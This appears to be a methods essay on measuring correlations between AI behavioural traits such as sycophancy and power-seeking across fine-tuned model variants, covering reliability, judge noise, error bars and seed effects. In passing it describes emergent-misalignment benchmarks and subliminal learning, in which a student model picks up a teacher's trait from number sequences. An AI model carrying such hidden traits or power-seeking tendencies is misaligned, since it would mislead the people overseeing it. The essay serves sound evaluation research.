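Borrowing a reliability from another study is therefore risky. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports reliabilities between 0.927 and 0.995 for a questionnaire given to 25 models. Variants of a single base model probably differ much less than 25 separate models, so the same questionnaire would be less reliable for them.

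### Responses, questions and judges

Three things make a trait score noisy: the choice of questions, the judge, and random variation in the responses. The questions and the judge can also shift the scores of all variants by the same amount, which leaves r unchanged.

Luck affects the responses because a language model normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently each time. This luck is separate for each variant, so it always lowers reliability. Collecting more responses reduces the effect of luck.

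A set of hard questions might raise every variant's sycophancy score by ten points, which wouldn't change the correlation. But questions can also affect some variants more than others. A variant trained on bad medical advice might flatter users about their health but not about their poetry. Its score would then depend on how many health questions the researchers happened to write.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) found a large effect of this kind when they gave 2,365 multiple-choice questions to 15 small open models. They used four wordings of the instructions, each with and without two solved examples in the prompt. Adding the examples lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points under three of the wordings and by 51 under the fourth, while Falcon3-3B's accuracy barely changed. Averaged over the wordings, Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points lower than Llama-3.2-3B without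 the examples and 16.6 points higher with them. The models answered without randomness, so repeating the same prompts would not have revealed these differences.

Judges also differ in both ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 judge models score 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's. Yet all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, because a judge's overall harshness doesn't affect the correlation.

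Sunkavalli also broke down the variance of the scores by source. About 60% came from differences between essays, 17% from some judges being harsher overall than others, 15% from particular judges liking or disliking particular essays or topics, and 8% from a judge giving the same essay different scores on different calls. By substituting variants for essays, we can use these shares to estimate how reliable the scores would be under different judging arrangements.

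| Who scores the variants | Reliability |
|---|---|
| A different judge for each variant, one call | 0.60 |
| One judge for all variants, one call | 0.72 |
| One judge for all variants, unlimited calls | 0.80 |
| Three judges, each scoring all variants once | 0.89 |

Using one judge for everything eliminates differences in harshness. Repeated calls to that judge then remove only the 8%, so adding two more judges helps more than any number of extra calls. Much of that 8% comes from the temperature setting, which controls how random the judge's word choices are, so it can be avoided without extra calls. With the temperature at zero, one of the judges gave identical scores every time.

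Hunter and colleagues used one judge to score all 24 traits, then had a second judge re-score 50 responses per trait. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 overall, but for individual traits it ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. These correlations are for single responses, whereas a trait score is the average of a hundred or more. Averaging removes most of the random disagreement between judges, but it doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias against one variant's style.

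### Averaging repeated measurements

Averaging k measurements with independent errors divides the error variance by k and leaves the true variance alone. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula, where ρ is the reliability of one measurement:

reliability of the average = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If one run of a test has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two runs has a reliability of 1/1.5, or 0.67. The table applies this calculation to both traits and shows how many variants are needed to detect a true correlation of 0.3.

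| Measurements averaged | Reliability | Variants for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 347 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 194 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 134 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 106 |

The first extra measurement reduces the number of variants needed by 153, and the next two together reduce it by another 60. However many measurements are taken, at least 85 variants are still needed.

Ellis explains that the formula is sure to hold if the added measurements are of the same kind as the old ones and equally noisy. Their errors also have to be independent, a condition researchers are likely to violate. Asking the same ten questions four times as often gives four times as many samples of the luck in the responses, but it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions. Asking four times as many questions reduces both kinds of noise.

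### Estimating reliability from the scores

A researcher can estimate a test's reliability by dividing its questions at random into two halves, scoring every variant on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores across variants. This correlation is the reliability of half the test. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 converts it to the reliability of the full test. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.6, the full test has a reliability of 1.2/1.6, or 0.75.

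Reliability can also be estimated from repeated runs instead of halves. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares human survey results with models' ratings of how people in different societies see everyday behaviour. For each situation, it calls a model five times per society. Across societies, it correlates the average of the first two calls with the average of the next two, then uses the Spearman–Brown formula to project the result to all five calls. It does the same with the survey respondents. The square root of the survey's reliability is the highest correlation we could expect from a perfect prediction of the true survey averages.

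When each variant has several runs, an intraclass correlation uses all of them to estimate reliability by comparing two mean squares. The mean square within variants (MSW) is the average variance among runs of the same variant. The mean square between variants (MSB) is the variance of the variants' averages multiplied by the number of runs per variant, K. If the variants were all identical, MSW and MSB would be about equal. The estimated reliability is 1 − MSW/MSB for the average of K runs and (MSB − MSW)/[MSB + (K − 1)MSW] for a single run. With three runs per variant, an MSB of 80 and an MSW of 20, the estimates are 0.75 for the average and 0.5 for a single run.

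All these methods detect only the noise that changes between repetitions. Repeated runs with the same questions miss the noise from the choice of questions. A split by question includes that noise, but both methods miss the judge's consistent preferences. In Sunkavalli's data, repeated calls to one judge would suggest a reliability of 0.91 for a single call, but the share of variance common to the judges is 0.72. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that data from one judge with one prompt can't separate the judge's errors from the properties of the responses. Estimating the effect of the judge's preferences requires a second judge to score at least a subset of the variants.

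Reliability estimates are also imprecise, because they come from correlations across the same limited number of variants. If two halves of a test correlate at 0.5 across 50 variants, the estimate is 0.67, but its 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.81.

### Correcting the correlation for noise

If the reliabilities are known, Spearman's formula can also be reversed to estimate the true correlation, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. An observed r of 0.21 with two reliabilities of 0.7 gives an estimate of 0.21/0.7 = 0.30. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), for example, applies this correction to rank correlations, using reliabilities from split halves.

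The correction recovers the size of the correlation but adds no power, because it multiplies the estimate and its uncertainty by the same factor. Suppose 85 variants gave the r of 0.21. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.41, so the result is not significant. Dividing by 0.7 raises the top of the interval to 0.58, but the bottom is still just below zero.

Measuring a correlation precisely therefore takes more variants when the scores are noisy, even with the correction. *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019) found in simulations that estimating noise-free correlations required samples approaching 490 in typical research. Schönbrodt and Perugini recommended about 250 for uncorrected correlations.

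Underestimating reliability makes the correction to the correlation too large. Ellis warns that this can happen with Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability based on how well the questions in a test agree, because alpha is generally a lower bound on reliability.

Li and Ni show how badly the correction can fail. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each, and two scores for how difficult an image is for a neural network to learn. One score measures the size of the network's error early in training, and the other measures how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates during training. Li and Ni averaged each score over two training seeds and correlated the scores within each class. They then estimated the reliabilities from the same two seeds and applied the correction. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation fell outside the possible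 range of −1 to 1, and the largest was about 24,000.

Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, as low as −0.06. An estimate is negative when runs of the same image happen to differ more than expected from the differences between the averages of different images. Dividing by a number close to zero produces a very large correlation.

Li and Ni also prove that the correction's mean squared error is infinite, even counting only the cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive. This is because an estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An estimate falls between 0.005 and 0.01 about half as often as between 0.01 and 0.02, because the range is half as wide, but the squared correction is about twice as large there. Both ranges therefore add about the same amount to the mean squared error. So does the range from 0.0025 to 0.005, and each further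 halving, so the sum grows without limit. The proof doesn't require normally distributed noise, and it still holds if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate seeds.

This matters little in a large study with reasonably reliable scores, because the chance of an estimate near zero falls exponentially as the number of units the correlation is computed across (images here, variants in a trait study) grows. But with a few dozen variants and noisy scores, an estimate near zero is a real danger.

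Li and Ni's alternative applies the correction only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero. For each trait, it tests whether MSB exceeds MSW by a margin that noise alone would produce less than 10% of the time. With 50 variants and three runs each, passing requires an estimated reliability above about 0.26. If either trait fails, the method reports the correlation and labels it uncorrected. If both pass, it divides by upper confidence bounds on the reliabilities instead of the estimates. Each bound has a 90% chance of being at least as high as the true reliability, so the method tends to correct too little rather than too much. With 50 variants and three runs, it can multiply the correlation by at most 2.12.

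These bounds assume that every unit is equally noisy, which often won't be true of trait scores. A variant that is sycophantic 1% of the time gives a less noisy score than one that is sycophantic half the time. When the noise depends strongly on the score, the method calculates a second bound by resampling the units and divides by the larger bound.

Li and Ni tested the method on simulated studies with a true correlation of 0.4, three runs per unit, and a reliability of 0.2 for the average of the three runs. The table shows the mean squared error of three approaches.

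| Units | No correction | Ordinary correction, capped at ±1 | Li and Ni's method | Studies left uncorrected by their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.048 | 12% |

With 500 units, the method cuts the error by more than half, from 0.105 to 0.048. With 20 to 100 units, it makes almost no difference because it usually leaves the estimate uncorrected. That is still far better than the ordinary correction, which makes the estimates much worse at those sizes.

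A reliability of 0.2 is very low, but even with more reliable scores, the method helps small studies only slightly. At a reliability of 0.5 with 50 units, it reduces the error from 0.060 to 0.055. Its caution also makes it less accurate when the true correlation is strong. With 50 units, a reliability of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.8, its error is 0.42, compared with 0.29 for a method that uses simulation to choose a minimum value for the reliabilities.

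A group with fewer than 100 variants and noisy scores should therefore report the uncorrected correlation alongside the estimated reliabilities, and focus on reducing the noise.

### Noise that strengthens a correlation

Attenuation assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If both scores come from the same responses, the same judge or the same training run, their errors may rise and fall together. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* works through the mathematics of an error that enters two measurements at once. The variance of the shared error adds to the top of the fraction for r if it pushes both scores the same way, and subtracts from it if it pushes them in opposite directions. If the errors correlate at c, then

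observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y) + c × √[(1 − reliability of X) × (1 − reliability of Y)]

If trait scores have reliabilities of 0.7 and their errors correlate at 0.5, the scores for two unrelated traits will correlate at 0.15. Training more variants makes this false correlation more likely to be statistically significant. With 347 variants, it would be significant 80% of the time. Dividing by the reliabilities doesn't help, since it enlarges the false part of a correlation along with the rest.

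Judges produce such errors by letting a general impression influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. In Sunkavalli's main experiment, the judges gave each essay five sub-scores in a single call, and the sub-scores agreed with each other more than the model of essay quality could explain. When six of the cheaper judges scored each aspect in a separate call instead, the typical leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A study that asks one judge to rate a response for sycophancy and power-seeking together could reduce the problem by using a separate call for each trait.

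Using a different judge for each trait should help further, but judge models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judge models on about 1,000 items and found that their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

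Using separate questions for each trait prevents chance variation in the responses from affecting both scores. Hunter and colleagues did this, and also checked whether the example answers for one trait scored high or low on the others. They removed questions that clearly affected more than one unintended trait, then had a model rewrite or replace them. But the same judge scored all the traits, so some of the correlation between sycophancy and power-seeking in their data could come from the judge's scoring biases.

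If two judges score every variant on both traits, researchers can check whether errors that affect both of a judge's scores are inflating the correlation. They can correlate one judge's sycophancy scores with the other's power-seeking scores, and compare the result with the correlation from a single judge. If the single-judge correlation is clearly higher, such errors are probably inflating it, and the cross-judge correlation is the better estimate. The cross-judge correlation may still be somewhat too high, because the judges make some of the same mistakes.

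Changing the judge partway through a study also adds shared error. In Sunkavalli's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. If a provider made such a switch after half the variants had been scored, and both trait scores fell by that much, two unrelated traits would correlate at about 0.12. Scoring all variants with one fixed version avoids this. If the provider can change the model without notice, researchers can re-score a fixed set of responses at intervals. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays reliably detected four of the five version changes tested, while detecting the smallest change took about 100.

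Chance events in training can also affect both scores, because both describe the same trained model. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same seed. In a simulation with two seeds per score and a true correlation of 0.7, errors correlated at 0.3 raised the corrected correlation by 0.15. Each time the number of seeds doubled, this increase halved.

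To remedy this, they took the two scores from different seeds. Across all 50,000 images, the first score from one seed correlated at 0.64 with the second score from another. Correcting this correlation with reliabilities from two further seeds raised it to 0.88. A trait study could do the same by training each recipe with two seeds, measuring sycophancy in one of the resulting variants and power-seeking in the other, and correlating the scores across recipes. This doubles the number of training runs, and it makes sense only if the study is about recipes, so that differences between seeds count as noise.

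## Why evaluation scores need error bars

An error bar shows how far a score might be from the result of a much longer test. In a correlation study, researchers can estimate the test's reliability from the error bars on the variants' scores and the spread of those scores, without repeating the test. Many evaluation papers still don't report error bars.

### The questions are a sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that an evaluation is an experiment and that researchers should analyse it like one. The questions in a test are a sample from a much larger set of questions that someone could have asked. Researchers want to know the model's average over the larger set, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score across such samples:

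SE = √(variance of the question scores / number of questions)

If a judge marks each answer as showing the behaviour or not, and a share p of the n answers show it, the standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n]. For a variant that is sycophantic on 30% of 100 questions, this is √(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.046, or the 4.6 percentage points given in the previous section. The 95% interval runs from 21% to 39%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

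However, few tests are random samples from a larger set of questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any randomly chosen questions. The standard error measures only how much the score would vary if similar questions had been drawn instead. If every question in a sycophancy test is about poetry, the score can have a tiny error bar and still be a poor guide to sycophancy on other subjects.

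The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get most of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions i and j in the same group:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the scores in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within every group are identical, each group counts as a single question. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one.

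Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when several arithmetic problems come from the same template, with details such as the numbers changed. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one sample to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% confidence intervals stayed about equally wide, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

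Survey statisticians estimate this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74, so ten problems per template give a design effect of 7.7, and the 100 problems are about as informative as 13 unrelated ones. Trait tests could easily lose information in the same way if a language model writes a hundred questions by varying a few scenarios.

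### Comparing two models

Some questions are harder than others for almost every model. If two models answer the same questions, taking the difference on each question removes this shared difficulty. The standard error of the comparison is then

paired SE = √(variance of the differences / number of questions)

When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is smaller than it would be for two separate tests, provided the models tend to get the same questions wrong. In Miller's invented example, one model's 2.5-point lead over another on 5,000 mathematics questions is significant, while its 3.1-point deficit on 164 coding questions could be chance.

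Miller also gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ between two models with 80% power:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ²

ω² is the variance, from question to question, of the true difference between the models. σ² is the variance due to luck in a single answer, and K is the number of times each model answers each question. With no luck in the answers and ω² = 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. (The paper derives 1/9 from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 that correlate at 0.5 between the models. That calculation contains a slip. Such scores give 1/12, which requires 727 questions, while 1/9 fits a correlation of one third.)

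In this formula, n is the number of questions, and the number of models is always two. The formula is useful for checking whether fine-tuning made one variant more sycophantic than the base model. It doesn't give the number of variants needed to detect a correlation, because adding questions doesn't add points to the scatter plot.

### From error bars to reliability

More questions do help a correlation study by making the scores more reliable. Reliability equals one minus the error variance divided by the observed variance, as *Methods for Estimating Item-Score Reliability* (2018) sets out. The squared standard error of a score is an estimate of its error variance, so

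reliability ≈ 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of scores across variants)

Researchers in other fields already use standard errors to calculate reliability. *Anxiety Sensitivity and Intolerance of Uncertainty* (2025) measured people's brain responses to unpleasant pictures. The variance across people was 30.025 and the average squared standard error was 4.246, so the reliability was 0.86. For a slightly later part of the response to neutral pictures, it was 0.60.

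Suppose a set of variants misbehaves 20% of the time on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 100 independent responses per variant, the squared standard error is about 0.2 × 0.8/100 = 0.0016. The true variance is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the observed variance is about 0.0041 and the reliability is 1 − 0.0016/0.0041 = 0.61. The last column of the table shows the number of variants needed to detect a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% power if both traits had that reliability.

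| Independent responses per variant | Standard error (percentage points) | Reliability | Variants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.61 | about 230 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.86 | about 115 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.94 | about 97 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 85 |

Going from 100 to 400 responses halves the number of variants. After that the savings are small.

Like other estimates of reliability, this one is imprecise. With 85 variants and a true reliability of 0.61, the formula would usually give an estimate between 0.46 and 0.71.

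Miller's standard error can make a test look less reliable than it is when every variant answers the same questions. Part of that standard error reflects the choice of questions, which doesn't affect r if it raises or lowers every variant's score equally. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so a third of the squared standard error comes from differences between questions and the rest from luck in the answers. With 100 such questions and a true spread of 5 points, the formula would give a reliability of 0.40, but the real figure would be 0.60 if the same questions were hard for all the variants.

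As in a paired comparison, the solution is to subtract each question's average across variants from every variant's score on that question, then calculate the standard errors from what remains. The result is almost identical to Cronbach's alpha. This method still treats any tendency of particular questions to provoke particular variants as noise, which is right if the questions are meant to represent a larger set.

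### Repeated answers to a few questions

The responses in the table are independent, meaning each one answers a new question. Repeated answers to the same question improve the score's precision less, because they reduce only the random variation in the answers to each question. In Miller's example, the squared standard error falls by a third with two answers per question instead of one, by half with four, and would fall by two thirds with unlimited answers.

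A correlation study suffers only from the differences between questions that vary from variant to variant. Suppose these make up 10% of the variance in single responses in the example with a 20% misbehaviour rate. One answer to each of 100 questions gives a reliability of 0.61. Ten answers to each of ten questions, the format Hahm and colleagues used, have a design effect of 1.9, so the 100 responses are worth about 53 and the reliability falls to about 0.45. Even unlimited answers to the ten questions would only raise it to 0.61. (Ten questions were enough for Hahm and colleagues, who were looking for much larger differences.)

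Repeats are more useful when there are many questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment with about 400 questions for each of eight behaviours and ten responses to each open-ended question. Under the same assumptions, 400 questions give a reliability of 0.86 with one answer each and 0.97 with ten.

If a model's answer is a single word, such as yes or no, researchers can eliminate the random variation in its answers by reading off the probability the model gives to each word. Miller warns against setting the model's temperature to zero instead, which makes it always pick the most likely word. This also removes the noise, but it can hide the trait. A variant that gives the sycophantic answer to every yes-or-no question 40% of the time would score 0%. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature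 to zero triples the variance between questions, which repeated answers can't reduce.

### Small tests and rare behaviour

Miller's 95% intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, accept that this works for tests with thousands of questions but argue that it fails for smaller ones. Many specialised tests have fewer than a hundred questions.

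They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, using models with known success rates, and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true rate. The intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Those simulations used success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the problem is worse for rare behaviour. If a variant misbehaves 2% of the time, there is a 13% chance that it won't misbehave at all in 100 responses. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only zero. Overall, the interval contains the true 2% only about 87% of the time.

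Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, each of which takes a few lines of code. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from that rate. The Bayesian method starts with all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely and updates on the responses. After S bad responses out of N, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval is its middle 95%.

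| Bad responses out of 100 | Central limit theorem | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |

Bootstrap intervals, which resample the questions, were also too narrow in these simulations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found the same for tests with 15 to 100 questions and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about paired comparisons of yes-or-no scores, having found that a simple adjustment by Bonett and Price had better worst-case accuracy than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues and ran much faster.

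Accurate error bars are even harder to get from small tests when the questions are related. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even Miller's clustered intervals were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that gave each group of questions its own difficulty was accurate. Qiu found that with ten templates, intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the true value 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from other questions beforehand and widening the ordinary intervals to match raised this to between 93% and 98%. Researchers training many variants could estimate ρ from the first few and use it to choose questions for the rest.

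Ordinary standard errors still work for estimating reliability. A variant with no bad responses gets a standard error that is too small, but the reliability formula averages over all the variants, and the errors balance out. For independent responses, the average of p(1 − p)/(n − 1), with n − 1 instead of n as the divisor, is an unbiased estimate of the error variance, even in small tests. Using the wider Wilson intervals would make the reliability look too low.

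### What the error bars leave out

A narrow error bar can mislead if it covers only some of the noise. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, using one training seed for each of the 104 combinations. Their intervals come from resampling the questions, so they leave out variation between seeds, and the paper calls the gaps between models "lower bounds on the total uncertainty". Gemma-3-4B has a susceptibility score of 0.217, with an interval from 0.210 to 0.223, and the next model, Qwen3-32B, scores 0.197. The paper treats these scores as separated, but the intervals can't show whether the order would stay the same if the models were fine-tuned again with new seeds.

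Domingues and colleagues explain that running several seeds for all 104 combinations would have taken much more computing. That is a fair reason not to estimate seed variation for every model, and they are open about the omission. The extra computing does not justify leaving out error bars altogether, because anyone with the score on each question can calculate a standard error without collecting more responses. Seed variation may or may not count as noise in a correlation study, depending on whether the claim is about variants or recipes, as the next section discusses.

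Error bars based on questions also leave out error from the judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judge models rate answers from 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt. Some judges favoured particular systems, and asking more questions doesn't reduce that. With one judge drawn from the six current models among the nine, reliability can't exceed 0.80 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench or 0.92 on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, however many questions are asked. The limits could be lower for variants of a single base model, which probably differ less. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of rating each, the limit rose to 0.99, but they favoured whichever answer came first by 8.6 percentage points.

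A judge that agrees well with human raters can still be biased enough to mislead researchers. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of falsely finding a difference between two systems was highest, on most measures of agreement, when the judge agreed with humans at 0.80 to 0.90. A likely reason is that a slight bias in a consistent judge produces a detectable difference in scores, which researchers then mistake for a real difference between the systems. Arawjo's solution is to have people score a random subset of the responses and use those scores to correct the judge's scores.

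Anand also found a technical fault that can hide noise. The service that passed requests to the judges was storing and reusing their answers, so 99.8% of the repeated ratings were initially exact copies of earlier ones. These copies would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

### How papers report uncertainty

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anand looked at 227 more recent papers that used judge models to compare systems. Between 46% and 67% reported some kind of uncertainty, depending on who classified the papers, and about a fifth stated whether they had run the evaluation more than once. The two surveys cover different kinds of papers and count different things, so the higher figure doesn't prove that practice is improving.

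Many AI companies draw error bars that extend one standard error either side of the score. Arawjo objects in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, while readers treat it as nearly certain to. Some companies don't label their bars. Arawjo wants charts to show 95% intervals, with standard errors still reported. For tables, Miller prefers to print the standard error in brackets beneath each score, so that readers can calculate an interval. The two proposals are compatible.

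Checking whether error bars overlap is a poor way to judge whether two models differ. If the two scores are independent and their bars are equally long, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 when standard-error bars just touch and about 0.006 when 95% intervals just touch. When both models answered the same questions, the paired standard error is a better guide than either kind of bar.

Under a conference checklist reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), authors may use error bars of one standard error if they say so, but should preferably use two. They should also state which sources of variation the bars include. This matters more than the length of the bars, which readers can rescale themselves, because readers can't add seed variation that nobody measured.

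### What a correlation study should report

A study of trait correlations should report the number of variants, the number of questions, the number of answers per question, and which questions are related. It should also publish each variant's score and standard error for each trait. Publishing the scores on every question is better, because others can then group the questions differently or recalculate the reliability. On a scatter plot, 95% intervals on both axes let readers see whether the variants really differ or only appear to because of noise.

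The study should also state the reliability of each trait score, how the researchers estimated it, and whether the estimate includes noise from the questions, the judge and the training seed.

The correlation needs its own 95% interval, based on the number of variants rather than the number of responses. Researchers shouldn't widen this interval to account for the error bars on the individual scores, because the scatter of the points already includes the noise in those scores.

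## Which variants count as independent, and how the population shapes the correlation

Eighty variants made from 20 recipes, with four seeds each, may give no more precision than 27 unrelated variants. The more alike the variants of one recipe are, the more precision a study loses. The choice of variants also changes the correlation itself, because r is larger among variants that differ a lot than among nearly identical ones.

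### Claims about variants and claims about recipes

A claim about trained models, such as that sycophantic ones also tend to seek power, requires a correlation across variants. Two variants trained with the same recipe but different seeds are different models, and a developer could end up with either. If one flatters users more than the other, that is a real difference within the population.

Someone choosing between datasets needs a correlation across recipes, which shows whether datasets that tend to produce sycophantic models also tend to produce power-seeking ones. For this purpose, random variation between training runs of the same recipe is noise, and it weakens the correlation just as noisy responses do. Suppose 80% of the variance in each trait's scores lies between recipes, and the random variation between runs affects the two traits independently. With one seed per recipe, a true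 correlation of 0.3 across recipes would be measured as 0.24. Averaging four seeds per recipe raises it to 0.28.

Before treating differences between seeds as real, researchers need to rule out noise in the test. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) did this for two kinds of small agent that learn by trial and error to pick up a red ball on a grid. Each kind was trained with 30 seeds, and every finished agent was retested three times. Test noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for one kind and 37% for the other, so most of the differences were real. But test noise made up 76% of the variance in the yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, and retesting changed that verdict for 8 of 30 agents. A trait study that labels each variant as misaligned or not, instead of using its score, would probably have the same problem.

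### What a new seed changes

A new training seed changes only the random parts of a run, but these can still affect the score. The project behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) had been comparing recipes using one run each, assuming without saying so that a second run would give the same score. Repeated runs showed that the variation due to chance in training was about twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

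*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses seeds at two stages. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the sequences, and then ask the student for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning. One seed determines which numbers the teacher writes, and another controls the student's training. The seed for the numbers explained most of the variance in the effect, so the researchers repeated each experiment with six generated datasets by default.

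A new seed for the teacher produces a new dataset, and therefore a new recipe, even if the teacher and its instructions are the same. Ten training runs on one dataset would mostly measure that dataset's effect, so a claim about data from cat-loving teachers in general requires several datasets. Subliminal learning may be an extreme case, because the trait has to be transmitted through chance details of the numbers. Datasets of openly flattering answers probably vary less in their effect.

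Variants that share a trait and a teacher can still express the trait at very different rates if their training settings differ. Students of the cat-loving teacher mentioned cats in 39.0% of responses when trained with a LoRA rank of 8, compared with 1.4% at rank 128. Students of an eagle-loving teacher mentioned eagles in 22.8% of responses at rank 8 and 71.9% at rank 128.

Some papers use "seed" for something unrelated to training. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a seed is a scenario in which an auditing model tests each variant. More seeds of that kind make the scores more precise but don't add variants.

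### Variants that share a base model

Variants made from different datasets are still related if they share a base model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Part of a variant's score therefore comes from the base model's tendencies, which all variants of that model share.

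If a study uses only one base model, this shared part raises or lowers all the scores together and leaves r unchanged, but the result applies only to that base model. The shared part becomes a problem when a study combines several base models or collects variants that other people have published.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B and found that they belonged to six unrelated families. Some were fine-tuned from other models in the set, and some of these fine-tuned models had been fine-tuned again to produce others. The paper's tests detect a common origin by comparing two models' weights, which helps when documentation is missing. For example, the tests indicated that a leaked model from the company Mistral was related to Meta's Llama 2.

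Models can be more or less closely related. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that models favour partway through their calculations. After a correction for chance overlap, the average similarity was 0.332 between a base model and its fine-tuned version (based on only three pairs), 0.276 between members of the same lineage, and 0.166 between unrelated models.

Related models can also be alike in some respects but not others. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicted models' benchmark scores from those of their relatives. Simply averaging the relatives' scores worked well for specialist knowledge and complex reasoning, but poorly for following instructions. The resemblance may also differ between traits such as sycophancy and power-seeking, so researchers should measure it separately for each trait.

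### The effective number of variants

The intraclass correlation (ICC) of a trait is the share of the variance in its scores that lies between groups, such as recipes or base models. It also equals the correlation between the scores of two variants from the same group. If the true correlation between traits X and Y is close to zero and the N variants fall into equal groups of m, then

variance of r ≈ [1 + (m − 1) × ICC of X × ICC of Y] / N

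This follows from a more general result in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019). Each variant is paired with every variant, including itself, and each pair contributes the correlation between its X scores times the correlation between its Y scores. The variance is the sum of these products divided by N². If the variants are independent, only the N self-pairings contribute, each adding 1, so the variance is N/N², or 1/N. In groups of m, each variant also has m − 1 relatives, and each relative adds ICC of X × ICC of Y to the sum.

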